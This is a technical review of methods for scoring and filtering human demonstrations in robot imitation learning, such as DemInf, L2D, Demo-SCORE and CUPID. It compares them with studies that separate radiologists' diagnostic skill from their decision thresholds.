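Robot learning has largely moved on from recurrent networks, and Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, trained diffusion policies on robomimic's Can and Square recordings. Removing the recordings that an automatic score rated worst improved the policies, with results close to those from an ideal selection based on the researchers' skill labels. The paper cites robomimic as evidence that dropping the lowest-quality data helps. That is true for plain cloning, but dropping it hurt BC-RNN. The diffusion policies evidently behave more like plain cloning here, despite being newer than BC-RNN.

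Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the ranking of demonstrators can depend on what the policy sees. They had 18 novices, in three groups of six, use a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. One group saw the hand's real shape, another saw it as a set of highlighted points, and a third saw the same points with only the thumb and index finger highlighted. The third group succeeded most often, in 441 of 600 attempts, against 320 for the first. The researchers then trained diffusion policies on 100 successful recordings from each group. When the policies saw the scene as a cloud of 3D points, the third group's recordings gave the lowest success rate, 46.3%. When the policies saw the points on the hand and two on the mug, the same recordings gave the highest, 57.3%. The second group's recordings gave about 54% in both cases.

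The exact order means little because each group has only six people and the top two novice groups are only one point apart in the second comparison. The recordings of four experts gave the best policy under both kinds of input, at about 62% and 70%.

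## Scoring robot demonstrations before training

During training, ILEED and LEOS-IL estimate one skill level per operator and use it to choose which recordings to learn from. Several newer methods instead score each recording, or episode, before training and drop the worst ones, so any training method can use what remains. The score may come from the movement itself, the predictability of the actions, human quality labels, or the results of a policy trained on the same recordings.

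### Path length, jerk and repetition

The simplest scores need no labels, no trained policy and no robot. Path length adds up the distances the robot's wrist travels from one time step to the next. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so it is high when the wrist keeps stopping and correcting itself. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed both for their mug-in-box operators:

L = Σ_t ‖x_(t+1) − x_t‖ and J = (1/T) Σ_t ‖x‴_t‖

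Here x_t is the wrist position at step t, x‴_t is its third derivative and T is the number of steps. The researchers measured consistency with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of one such quantity over all of a person's successful attempts, divided by its mean. If someone's paths average 2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the coefficient is 0.25. The four experts moved the wrist 1.55 metres on average, compared with about 2 metres in every novice group. Their coefficient for wrist jerk was 0.242, compared with 0.348 for the novices who saw the robot hand's real shape.

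*TacMind* (2026), a benchmark for robots with a sense of touch, uses these measures to advise operators to avoid redundant motion, move smoothly and keep their repetitions consistent. It cites work by Sakr and colleagues that found a strong association between consistency and task success.

Mean jerk favours slow people, because the same path at half the speed has an eighth of the jerk. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* uses a version that corrects for speed:

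ln[(D³ / v²) · ∫ ‖x‴(t)‖² dt]

D is the movement's duration and v is its highest speed. If the same movement is made at half speed, D³ grows eightfold, 1/v² grows fourfold and the integral falls to 1/32 of its value, so the result stays the same.

Sojib and colleagues propose another measure because path length depends on where the objects are placed. They treat the position of the robot's hand as a signal and use a Fourier transform to split it into slow and fast oscillations. They then add up the power at all frequencies and rank recordings from the lowest total to the highest, reasoning that hesitation and corrections add power at high frequencies.

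However, a total over all frequencies no longer depends on how the power is spread among them. By a standard identity, Parseval's theorem, it equals

W = T · Σ_t ‖x_t‖²

Shuffling the time steps of a smooth recording would not change W, but W does increase with duration. If the hand stays in the same region for twice as many steps, W is four times as large. On robomimic's Can task, recordings averaged 304 steps for the least skilled pair and 143 for the most skilled, so the formula would give the least skilled pair about 4.5 times the score. The measure therefore probably works because poor recordings tend to be long. It takes about ten seconds on a dataset that takes five or six hours with the more elaborate methods below.

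### Predictable actions and varied situations

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, start from what a cloned policy needs. Their theory limits how far the states that the policy visits can drift from the demonstrator's:

drift ≤ (1/T) Σ_t (T − t) · D_t

D_t is the average difference at step t between the policy's action and the demonstrator's, in the states that the policy itself reaches. In a task of 100 steps, a difference at step 10 has a weight of 0.9 and the same difference at step 90 has a weight of 0.1, because an early error affects every later step.

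Belkhale and colleagues call this difference action divergence. Consistent demonstrators help keep it small because they are easier to copy. The second factor is transition diversity, the variety of states that follow a given state. Greater diversity improved performance until the recordings covered the possible situations too thinly. The two goals conflict because a hundred recordings of one route teach that route precisely, while a hundred recordings of different routes cover more ground but give only one example of each. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) reports that performance similarly rises and then falls as the paths in a dataset become more varied.

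Belkhale and colleagues found these quantities hard to measure in real datasets. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, propose a related number that can be estimated from a few dozen recordings. Their method, DemInf, uses the mutual information between states S and actions A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

H(A), the entropy of the actions, measures how varied they are overall. H(A|S) measures how varied they remain once the state is known. Imagine that a can stands to the left of the gripper half the time and to the right otherwise, and that an operator can move left or right:

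| Operator | H(A) | H(A\|S) | I(S; A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the can | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always moves left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always moves away from the can | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The first and last operators get the same score. Hejna and colleagues assume that every recording completes the task, which would exclude the last operator.

DemInf estimates how much each recording contributes to the mutual information of the whole dataset:

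1. Train two networks that compress states (including camera images) and short sequences of actions into short lists of numbers.
2. For each state-action pair, find the k-th nearest other pair. The distance between two pairs is the larger of the distance between their states and the distance between their actions. Call the result r.
3. Count the other pairs whose states lie within r, n_s, and those whose actions lie within r, n_a. The pair's score is −ψ(n_s + 1) − ψ(n_a + 1), where the digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm.
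4. Cap the extreme scores, average them over each recording and drop the recordings with the lowest averages.

When people respond to a state in similar ways, a state-action pair has close neighbours, so few states and actions fall inside the radius. With 10 of each, the score is −4.7. An unusual action in a familiar state has no close neighbours, so the radius grows and includes unrelated pairs. With 100 states and 100 actions inside it, the score is −9.2.

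Hejna and colleagues score whole recordings because the most important moments can be the least predictable. In the skilled operators' recordings of the Square task, the score was lowest while the gripper closed on the nut, so filtering out individual low-scoring state-action pairs would have removed the grasp.

DemInf needs neither labels nor test runs. On robomimic's Can task, cloned policies that used camera images did more than 10 percentage points better when DemInf filtered their training data. On Square, DemInf was the only method tested that improved on using all 300 recordings. For each of two tasks on a real arm, Hejna and colleagues also recorded demonstrations and made half of them deliberately clumsy. Training on the half DemInf scored highest always beat training on a random half. On the harder task, putting a pen in a cup, training on all 60 recordings did slightly better than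 training on DemInf's half.

### A ranking learned from labelled examples

Labels can settle which kind of consistency is the good kind. Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discern*, argue that estimating expertise without any is an ill-posed problem. Their method, L2D, learns from recordings that people have sorted into good, okay and bad:

1. Cut each recording into segments and add to every state the fraction of the recording that has passed, since the same position may be fine early on and a bad sign later.
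2. Train a network to place segments of equal quality close together and segments of different quality far apart.
3. Train a second network, the critic, to score segments from better recordings higher.
4. Fit a bell curve to the critic's scores for each quality level.
5. Assign each segment of an unlabelled recording to its most probable level, and rank recordings by their share of good segments.

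Kuhar and colleagues gave L2D the researchers' labels for half of robomimic's 300 Square recordings and had it pick 50 from the other half. When the same six people had made both halves, 43 of the 50 picks were good. They then trained BC-RNN, the recurrent cloning method, on those picks plus the 50 best recordings from the labelled half. It succeeded 66% of the time, the same as with perfect selection, compared with 54% using ILEED's picks and 44% using random ones.

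In a harder test, the people in the unlabelled half were all new to L2D, with only one person at each quality level. L2D still picked 39 good recordings out of 50. A policy trained only on those 50 picks reached 44%, compared with 46% for a perfect selection and 20% for a random one.

All of these comparisons hold the number of recordings fixed. In Mandlekar and colleagues' tests, BC-RNN reached 78% success when it trained on all 300 recordings, including the bad ones. Discarding 200 of them therefore seems to have lowered success more than a perfect choice of the other 100 raised it. Kuhar and colleagues report that L2D, compared with random selection, raised success on a real arm from 50% to 80% at stacking and from 30% to 53% at lifting. The stacking figures come from only ten attempts each.

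Rating each operator once would take less work than labelling recordings. *RoboCrowd* (2024) collected data from members of the public, who first did a tutorial. People who made better tutorial recordings tended to make better recordings afterwards, and those who rated their own control of the robot poorly tended to make worse ones. Both correlations were weak, so a tutorial can serve as a first screen but would misjudge many individuals.

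### The trained policy's own successes and failures

Human labels reflect what people think a robot should copy, and people can be wrong about that. An operator may reliably pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, while the robot that copies the grip keeps dropping it. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, therefore judge recordings by what happens when a policy imitates them. Their method, Demo-SCORE, works as follows:

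1. Train a policy on all the recordings, and save copies of it at several points during training.
2. Run each copy on the task and note which attempts succeed.
3. For every copy except the last, train a small classifier to predict from the robot's state whether the attempt will succeed.
4. Keep the classifier that best predicts the last copy's attempts.
5. Average its predictions over each demonstration, drop those that fall below the average for the attempts it learned from, and train a new policy on the rest.

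Step 4 matters because a classifier can learn the quirks of one copy. Average success on a simulated version of Square was 94.4% with this step and 88.5% without it.

Chen and colleagues mixed one skilled person's recordings of the Square task with recordings of scripted programs that held the nut differently. Every recording showed the task done successfully. A policy trained on the full mixtures succeeded 79.9% of the time, and adding that policy's own successful attempts to the training data raised this to 88.2%. Demo-SCORE reached 94.4% with 400 test runs and 92.0% with fewer than 100. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, it raised the success rate by almost 30 percentage points on average. One of the grips it filtered out held a marker pen by the edge of its cap. On a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans, success rose from 0% to 20%.

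The method needs a first policy that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The first policy never completed the jellybean task, so Chen and colleagues had to score the subtasks instead.

### Tracing a result back to the recordings

A classifier can notice that failures occur in certain states without identifying the recordings that caused them. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate the cause directly, using influence functions. These approximate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without training the model again. The influence of a demonstrated pair (s, a) on an action a′ that the policy took in state s′ is

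−∇log π(a′|s′)ᵀ · K⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(s, a)

The last factor, the gradient of the training loss ℓ, is the direction in which the pair pushes the model's parameters. The matrix K describes the curvature of the loss and converts that push into a shift in the parameters. The first factor converts the shift into a change in the log-probability of a′.

CUPID adds up these influences over every pair in a demonstration and every action in a test run. It multiplies the sum by 1 if the run succeeded and by −1 if it failed, then averages over the runs. Suppose there are two test runs, one success and one failure. A demonstration with a total influence of 3 on the success and 1 on the failure scores (3 − 1)/2 = 1. One with totals of 1 and 4 scores (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so CUPID removes it first.

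CUPID used 100 test runs per task in simulation and 25 on a real arm. On a knot-tying task with 160 recordings of varying quality, Agia and colleagues report that it improved on the original policy's success rate by 38%. They also built a task with misleading data, in which a robot had to pull out a book, vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally if not. The recordings contained equal numbers of vertical and horizontal pulls, but most of the horizontal ones appeared against a white background, so the policy learned to react to the colour and succeeded 44% of the time. After CUPID removed many of the horizontal pulls with a white background, success rose to 84%.

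On the same recordings, Demo-SCORE appeared to treat the book on top as the cause of the failures, although it was only present in them. DemInf gave higher scores to the horizontal pulls because they varied less, and its policy hardly improved.

### Rival scores on the same data

Agia and colleagues also compared the methods on robomimic data, using diffusion policies. DemInf kept the recordings with the best human labels, but the policies trained on CUPID's choices did as well or better. Demo-SCORE did poorly because a clumsy success and a failure pass through similar states. The benefit of filtering varied with the task. On Lift, where the arm only has to raise a cube, about 15% of the recordings were enough. On Square, removing almost any recording made the policy worse.

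Sojib and colleagues obtained a very different ranking. They removed half of the recordings from robomimic and from Layman2, which has 300 recordings of each task by 15 non-experts. These are the success rates, in percent, of diffusion policies that received object positions instead of camera images:

| Data | No filter | Human labels | DemInf | CUPID | Spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, robomimic | 91 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
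| Square, robomimic | 87 | 85 | 89 | 77 | 90 |
| Can, Layman2 | 31 | 71 | 78 | 21 | 86 |
| Square, Layman2 | 44 | 73 | 66 | 27 | 79 |

The spectral score is their own measure. CUPID made the policy worse in three of the four rows. On robomimic's Square, this agrees with Agia and colleagues' finding that nearly every recording there is useful, but the poor results on Layman2 are harder to explain. Both papers found that filtering does little for Square when the data come from robomimic's six operators. The large gains come from Layman2, where recordings are longer and full of trial and error. With camera images the differences were smaller, and no policy trained on Layman2 succeeded more than 34% of the time. Each paper's own method did best in its own tests, so the order of the leading methods remains uncertain.

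Sojib and colleagues also asked five residents of a retirement community, most of them around 80, to teach a robot to open a microwave. Each gave 15 to 20 demonstrations, which the researchers used to adapt π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy. The average success rate over 20 attempts per person was 15% with all the demonstrations, 27% with the 60% ranked highest by DemInf, and 38% with the 60% ranked highest by the spectral score. For one participant, though, DemInf's selection gave 35% and the spectral score's gave 15%.

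### Feedback instead of a filter

Discarding half of an 80-year-old's 20 demonstrations wastes much of the effort. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* instead describes a system, DQAF, that aims to improve the next recording. A vision-language model uses video frames from the attempt to estimate which step of the task the robot has reached and whether it is losing progress. At the same time, the software checks four measures from the robot's log against thresholds set from expert recordings: jerk, the share of time spent near a joint's limits, the share of time spent standing still, and how often the gripper opens and closes per second. A language model then generates feedback for the operator on what went wrong, when, and what to change.

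An expert judged 28 of 100 recordings to be failures. DQAF flagged 24 of those and wrongly flagged two successes. It took 43 seconds to produce feedback, or about 20 if it began the analysis during the attempt, while a human reviewer needed 15 seconds.

In the pilot study, three novices operated a humanoid robot. On the task of passing an object from one hand to the other, these were the averages over 30 attempts:

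| | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | No | No | Yes |
| Success rate | 67% | 53% | 87% |
| Errors per attempt | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Seconds per attempt | 45 | 72 | 51 |

Only one person received feedback, so the difference could easily reflect differences between the people rather than the effect of coaching. The measure of success is also circular, because an attempt counted as successful if DQAF found three errors or fewer. The study therefore partly tests whether people learn to meet the coaching system's own criteria. Nobody trained a policy on the recordings to test whether the coaching had made them more useful.

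### Repeated habits and rare recoveries

Most of the scores that need neither labels nor test runs treat consistent data as good data. This fails most plainly when someone repeats a mistake. An operator who makes the same detour on every attempt, with paths averaging 3 metres and a standard deviation of 0.15, has a coefficient of variation of 0.05. One whose paths average 1.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.3 has a coefficient of 0.2, and so appears four times as variable. Discarding failed recordings would not help, because both operators complete the task. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in DemInf. A robot that pauses for a long time is highly predictable, so they advise removing pauses before scoring. Equipment can also be consistently wrong. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* warns that a policy learns a calibration error as if it were a real feature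 of the task.

Skilled people can also look inconsistent when the recording lacks something they relied on. If an operator uses a side view to decide when to close the gripper, but the dataset contains only a blocked front view, the gripper seems to close at random moments. Consistency therefore depends on what the policy observes. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' study, one novice group was the most consistent on four of five measures, and its recordings gave the weakest policy with one kind of input and the strongest with the other.

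Recoveries from trouble are usually rare in demonstrations. In DemInf's calculation, a state that few recordings contain has no close neighbours, so the radius grows to include many unrelated actions, which probably lowers the score. Losing recoveries may not matter, since policies in Agia and colleagues' knot-tying task improved without the weaker recordings, which contained retries and recoveries. But Chen and colleagues warn that Demo-SCORE, too, may leave the policy with experience of fewer states, and they recommend it only for the last stage of training.

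Agia and colleagues tested what happens when the less common behaviour in the recordings is the one that works. A robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. In 80 recordings the operator slid the bin, and in 40 the operator first picked it up and set it down closer to the shelf. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and a policy trained on all 120 recordings failed every time. DemInf rated the more varied pick-and-place recordings as lower in quality, and its policy kept sliding the bin. Demo-SCORE could not run because it had no successes to learn from. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding recordings, and its policies succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. CUPID had the advantage of test runs with the altered bin, whereas DemInf had only the recordings, in which sliding always worked.

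## When a different style looks like low skill: radiologists and robot operators

Selecting recordings with scores that favour consistency can discard a good strategy because few people use it. Methods that estimate a skill level for each person can similarly underrate a skilled person whose style is uncommon.

Suppose three drivers pass the same obstacle many times without ever touching it. Two of them pass on the left 90% of the time, and the other passes on the right 90% of the time. ILEED allows for only one best policy plus random error, so that policy must favor one side. If it favors left, ILEED fits two drivers exactly but has to model the third as choosing a side at random, which lowers the log-likelihood by 0.37 for each choice she made. Favoring right would double the total reduction, because two drivers would be modeled that way. Maximum likelihood therefore selects left, gives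 her a skill of zero and gives her recordings no weight.

The learned policy passes on the left, which is harmless in itself. But if ILEED uses one skill level per person, her choice to pass on the right also reduces the weight given to her braking and steering, which were as good as anyone's. And if a parked lorry blocks the left, the policy has almost no examples of passing on the right.

The Dawid–Skene model would go further and estimate that she is wrong 90% of the time, which would fit the record perfectly. With ILEED, the problem is at least detectable, because the model predicts that she goes right half the time. A user who noticed the gap between that prediction and the record would know that she was not acting at random, but the same gap would appear if she were repeating a mistake.

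### Hits and false alarms

Doctors who read X-rays differ in much the same way, and their patients' later health provides some evidence about who was right. A radiologist's hit rate (her sensitivity, in the two-coin model's terms) is the share of pneumonia cases she catches, and her false-alarm rate is the share of patients without pneumonia whom she diagnoses with it. Any radiologist can raise her hit rate by lowering her threshold, so that she acts on weaker signs, but her false-alarm rate then rises too. Her ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots one rate against the other for every possible threshold. Changing her threshold moves her along this curve, which is determined by her skill.

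Here are three doctors who each see 1,000 similar patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia:

| Doctor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cases missed | False alarms | Patients diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 5 | 190 | 235 |
| B | 70% | 6% | 15 | 57 | 92 |
| C | 70% | 20% | 15 | 190 | 225 |

A and B differ mainly in threshold. In the textbook model, each X-ray leaves an impression of how suspicious it looks, and the impressions from sick and healthy patients form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between the curves measures skill. It is about 2.1 standard deviations for both A and B and 1.4 for C. C is worse than both, with as many misses as B but over three times as many false alarms, and as many false alarms as A but three times as many misses. Someone who looked only at how many patients each doctor diagnosed would group C with A and treat B as the outlier.

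In *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing*, a radiologist with 8 years' experience caught 73% of tuberculosis cases and correctly cleared 82% of the other patients. One with 22 years' experience caught 84% but cleared only 63%, which could mostly reflect a lower threshold for diagnosing tuberculosis. One with 15 years' experience did worse than the 8-year radiologist on both measures, at 69% and 74%, which suggests lower skill. Only 55 patients had tuberculosis, so the differences in the share of cases caught are uncertain.

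### Separating skill from preference in 4.7 million X-rays

Economists who study differences between doctors have often made the opposite mistake to ILEED's, treating all the variation as preference. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) allows for differences in both skill and preference. It uses chest X-rays taken between 1999 and 2015 in emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration, with a main sample of 4,663,840 cases and 3,199 radiologists.

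Each X-ray normally went to whichever radiologist was on call. Assignment was close to random among patients who arrived at the same place at similar times, so each radiologist should have had about the same share of patients with pneumonia. This near-random assignment takes the place of having several doctors read each X-ray.

Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one between 12 hours and 10 days later. False alarms are harder to identify, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether she had pneumonia. But their rate can be calculated from the diagnosis rate, the miss rate and the share of patients who have the disease. Of all doctor B's patients, 5% have pneumonia and 1.5% have it but are missed, so she correctly diagnoses 3.5%. Since she diagnoses 9.2% in total, the other 5.7% are false alarms,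 which is 6% of the 95% who are healthy.

Going from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th raised a patient's chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates raised the chance of leaving with undiagnosed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, which would not happen if they differed only in their threshold for diagnosis.

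That result rules out equal skill without any further model. If two radiologists have similar patients and can be ranked by skill, the one who both diagnoses more patients and misses more cases must be less skilled. The one who diagnoses fewer patients must be less skilled if she misses more cases and the difference in misses is larger than the difference in diagnoses. When one radiologist diagnoses more and misses somewhat fewer, as A does compared with B, these rules don't show which of them is more skilled.

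Chan and colleagues add a statistical model to estimate each radiologist's skill and preference. In the model, a patient has pneumonia if a hidden severity exceeds some cutoff, and the radiologist sees a noisy signal of that severity. Her skill is the correlation between signal and severity, which averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. Her preference is how many times worse she considers a miss than a false alarm, which averaged 6.71 and ranged from 5.60 to 7.91.

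If missing a case of pneumonia is 6.71 times as bad as diagnosing it in a patient who doesn't have it, a radiologist should diagnose whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 1/(1 + 6.71), or 13%. In the estimated range of skill, a less accurate radiologist can rule out pneumonia for fewer patients, so she should diagnose it more often. Some of what looks like a cautious style is therefore a sensible response to low skill.

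Chan and colleagues then simulated the same radiologists with one source of variation removed at a time:

| Everyone given the same | Fall in variation of diagnosis rates | Fall in variation of miss rates |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 39% | 78% |
| Preference | 29% | No significant change |

The shares in a column need not add up to 100% because each row comes from a separate simulation. Preferences affect how many people receive antibiotics, but they have hardly any effect on the differences in how many go home with untreated pneumonia.

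The distinction changes what a hospital should do. In the simulations, imposing one threshold on all radiologists would leave patients worse off, because weaker readers could no longer make up for their uncertainty by adjusting their thresholds. Pairing radiologists at random and combining their signals would close 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis. Chan and colleagues call this an upper bound, since it assumes partners' errors are independent.

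### How far to trust the split

The most obvious objection is that some radiologists may have had sicker patients. Chan and colleagues found small but statistically significant differences between radiologists' patients in the full data. But the link between diagnosing more and missing more was stronger when they looked only at the 44 of 104 hospital units where patients' ages were balanced across radiologists. They also tried all 1,024 combinations of ten groups of patient characteristics as controls, and none brought the link close to zero.

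A missed case also enters the data only if the patient comes back and the next doctor diagnoses the pneumonia. Restricting the data to people who relied heavily on the veterans' system, or to pneumonia serious enough for a hospital stay, gave similar results. Some patients caught pneumonia after the X-ray, or had it at too early a stage to be visible. The model accounts for this with an estimate that 2.6% of patients without detectable pneumonia developed it later.

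Two other objections are harder to answer. The exact split depends on the bell-curve model, because without it, only some pairs of radiologists can be ranked from the data. The calculated hit rate also exceeded 100% for 597 radiologists (18.7%), and Chan and colleagues capped it. The ranking rules do not need these figures, but the percentages in the table depend on the model.

The study's labels are also broad. "Skill" includes effort, help from colleagues and how clearly the radiologist reports to the treating doctor. More skilled radiologists spent longer on their reports and wrote shorter ones. "Preference" includes mistaken beliefs, since a radiologist who overrates her own accuracy sets the same threshold as one who cares less about misses. The study separately estimates how well radiologists distinguish sick patients from healthy ones and what threshold they use for a diagnosis, but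 it doesn't show why they use that threshold.

### Agreement makes the middle doctor right

The Dawid–Skene model can use agreement to estimate separate hit and false-alarm rates for each observer if their errors are independent, but differences in threshold break that condition.

Suppose three doctors read the same X-rays and rank them in the same order, from most to least suspicious. The strict doctor diagnoses disease in the top 5%, the moderate one in the top 10% and the lenient one in the top 20%. Only one set of error rates fits their answers, apart from the solution with yes and no swapped. Under those rates, the moderate doctor is perfect, the strict one misses half the cases and the lenient one has an 11% false-alarm rate.

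The model would give that answer whether pneumonia really began at the top 5%, 10% or 20% of the ranking. If it began at 20%, the lenient doctor would be perfect and the moderate one would miss half the cases. The doctors in this example are equally skilled, so the whole pattern comes from their thresholds. Only the patients' later health could show which threshold was right.

The same caution applies when one expert's judgment is the standard. *Can clinicians identify community-acquired pneumonia on ultralow-dose CT?* had ten clinicians read the same 128 scans and compared their readings with a radiologist's assessment. By that standard, the clinicians caught 62% to 94% of the pneumonia cases and correctly cleared 30% to 89% of the other scans. But a clinician who spotted pneumonia that the radiologist had missed would be marked wrong.

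A robotics laboratory could copy the design used to study radiologists by giving operators random starting positions and recording the outcome of each attempt. But many datasets keep only the successful attempts, which removes most of that evidence. Methods that estimate skill from demonstrations therefore use other evidence, and the choice of evidence determines which mistakes they can make.

### Learning several styles at once

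One approach keeps all the styles instead of ranking them. The policy then has to represent a range of actions, because the average of two good styles can be useless. *Physical AI* (2026) describes an insertion task with a tolerance of 1 millimetre, on which a method that scores possible actions and picks a good one succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for predicting the average action. A policy that keeps several styles may still start with one strategy and switch to another halfway through.

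Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, dealt with switching by adding a style code to GAIL. The learner draws a code c at the start of a run and keeps it to the end. Besides the usual reward for resembling the demonstrators, the learner earns a bonus when a separate network Q can guess the code from its behaviour τ:

bonus = E[log Q(c|τ)] + H(c)

H(c) is the entropy of the code, which is log 2, or 0.69, for two equally likely codes. The bonus is 0.69 if the network always guesses the code correctly and zero if it guesses at random. The learner therefore does best by giving each code a recognisable behaviour that the demonstrations also contain, such as overtaking on the left for one code and on the right for the other, so nobody has to label the styles.

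The only evidence here is that the recordings fall into distinguishable groups. People who brake late are as distinguishable as people who pass on the right, so a shared fault can get its own code. Someone still has to choose which code to use, and in the tests of VILD that choice required the true reward.

*Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) also infers goals. Its method, MSRD, learns one task reward shared by all demonstrators and a separate reward for each person's strategy, so it treats differences between demonstrators as style. It trains a policy for each demonstrator, compares the policy's behaviour with that person's recordings, and uses the comparison to adjust both rewards.

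IRLEED splits rewards in almost the same way as MSRD, into a shared goal and a personal deviation, but it discards the deviation as bias. MSRD keeps the deviation because it assumes that all the demonstrators are experts. If one driver values speed more than the others do, IRLEED treats this as a fault and MSRD treats it as a preference, and the recordings are consistent with either interpretation. Neither method can detect a fault that all the demonstrators share.

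### Asking newcomers to match the first operator

Keeping every style takes a lot of data. When a laboratory has a working policy and adds a few recordings from someone new, the new person's style may be too rare to learn well but still common enough to interfere. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, using tasks such as putting a nut on a peg. One operator reaches across the table and then down, while another reaches down and then across. Both ways work, and most people probably don't notice which one they use.

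Their measure of compatibility starts with five networks trained on the first operator's recordings. For each new state-action pair, it asks whether the five predictions agree and how far their average lies from the action the newcomer took:

- If the predictions disagree (their standard deviation is above a threshold η), the situation is new to the policy and the pair scores 1, whatever the action was.
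- Otherwise the score is 1 − min(d²/λ, 1), where d² is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual action and λ is a second threshold.

With λ = 0.4, a squared difference of 0.1 in a familiar state scores 0.75, and one of 0.4 or more scores zero. The rule accepts actions that differ from the policy's unless the state is familiar. Gandhi and colleagues set the thresholds using one compatible and one incompatible recording.

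On robomimic's Square task, a policy trained on 50 recordings by one proficient operator succeeded 38.7% of the time. Adding the least compatible operator's recordings cut that to 27.3%, and filtering them by compatibility brought it back to 37.3%. Adding more recordings from the original operator instead raised success to 54.3%, or 61.0% with the filter. But the two less compatible operators were the pair robomimic labels "okay", so lower skill might explain their results just as well as a different style. The filter did not help on a task of putting a hammer in a drawer, where one newcomer's data cut success from 24.7% to 4.0% with or without it.

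Gandhi and colleagues then used the measure to coach people. Each newcomer watched five examples of the first operator's style and saw a green or red signal while recording. The software rejected recordings in which too many actions were incompatible, and showed the person the three worst stretches next to similar moments from the first operator. These are the success rates after retraining, in percent:

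| Task | Newcomers | First operator's data only | Plus uncoached recordings | Plus coached recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut, simulated | 16 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 15.7 |
| Hammer, simulated | 4 | 24.7 | 20.8 | 31.8 |
| Sliding an egg onto a plate, real arm | 4 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 85.0 |

In the egg task, the first operator always tipped the pan forward. Some uncoached newcomers tipped it sideways, and the retrained policy moved sideways and forward at once and failed. The study is small. In the hammer and egg tasks, everyone first recorded without coaching, so practice could account for part of the gain. In the round-nut task, where coaching was randomly assigned, the gain was 6.1 points.

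The evidence is how closely a demonstrator matches whoever recorded first, and Gandhi and colleagues name this as their biggest assumption. In their example, if the first recordings show someone pouring cereal before milk, the system will steer everyone towards cereal first, whatever they prefer. With the three drivers, it would teach the one who passes on the right to pass on the left. That is a reasonable request when the side doesn't matter, and it doesn't imply that she drives badly. But if the first operator has a bad habit, the coaching will spread it to the others.

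Some laboratories now give operators a written style to follow. Under the instructions in *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (2026), operators should finish most tasks within 20 seconds, keep moving, keep the relevant objects in view of both wrist cameras and press buttons with the gripper closed. Some of these rules concern quality, while others only make operators' styles more alike. The researchers also collected several hundred recordings that began where earlier policies tended to get stuck, because recordings in a uniform style would include few such situations.

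### A majority made of two styles

A filter that compares people with the majority need not reject every unusual style. *Good in Bad (GiB)* tests this with 60 recordings of a robot picking up a pot that has two handles. The robot uses the left handle in 20 recordings and the right handle in another 20, and the remaining 20 contain errors. GiB's filter and DemInf, the filter based on mutual information, both found all the faulty recordings and kept recordings of both handles. GiB's filter learned a representation that grouped recordings of the two handles together, while other representations split them into separate clusters.

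GiB assumes that good recordings outnumber bad ones, and defines a bad recording as one that is inconsistent with most of the others. Good recordings easily outnumber bad ones in the pot test, because each good style is as common as the errors. A good style that appeared in three of 60 recordings would be a harder test, and so would consistent errors.

A test is also easier than ordinary use when the faulty recordings are known. *CuraEval* (2026) notes that studies with planted defects have had to distinguish finding a defect from improving the policy, and that recording length can confound the results. It therefore tests scores on natural differences between operators, which mix style and skill.

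### Outcomes, the operator's past and the user's wishes

Chen and colleagues' Demo-SCORE comes closest to the radiologists' study because it judges a strategy by whether attempts that use it succeed. Every recording it starts from shows a success, so the operators' own results cannot be used to compare the strategies. In one task, the filter tended to drop recordings in which the arm approached a strawberry from above and keep those in which it approached from the side.

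But the robot makes these attempts, and Chen and colleagues say that a strategy may do poorly either because it is unreliable or because the data contain too few examples of it. With the three drivers, a policy might pass badly on the right only because just one of them usually passed on that side. Removing her recordings could raise the success rate, but that wouldn't show that she was a worse driver. The radiologists' study avoids this problem by judging each doctor on her own patients.

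In *Keypose Exploration* (2026), the data for the Square task contain three ways of turning the nut before placing it. Giving the policy a predicted key position for the gripper leads each attempt towards one of the three. A separate check removes positions that the robot cannot reach. This rules out a style only for a particular robot, and does not show whether the person who used it was skilled.

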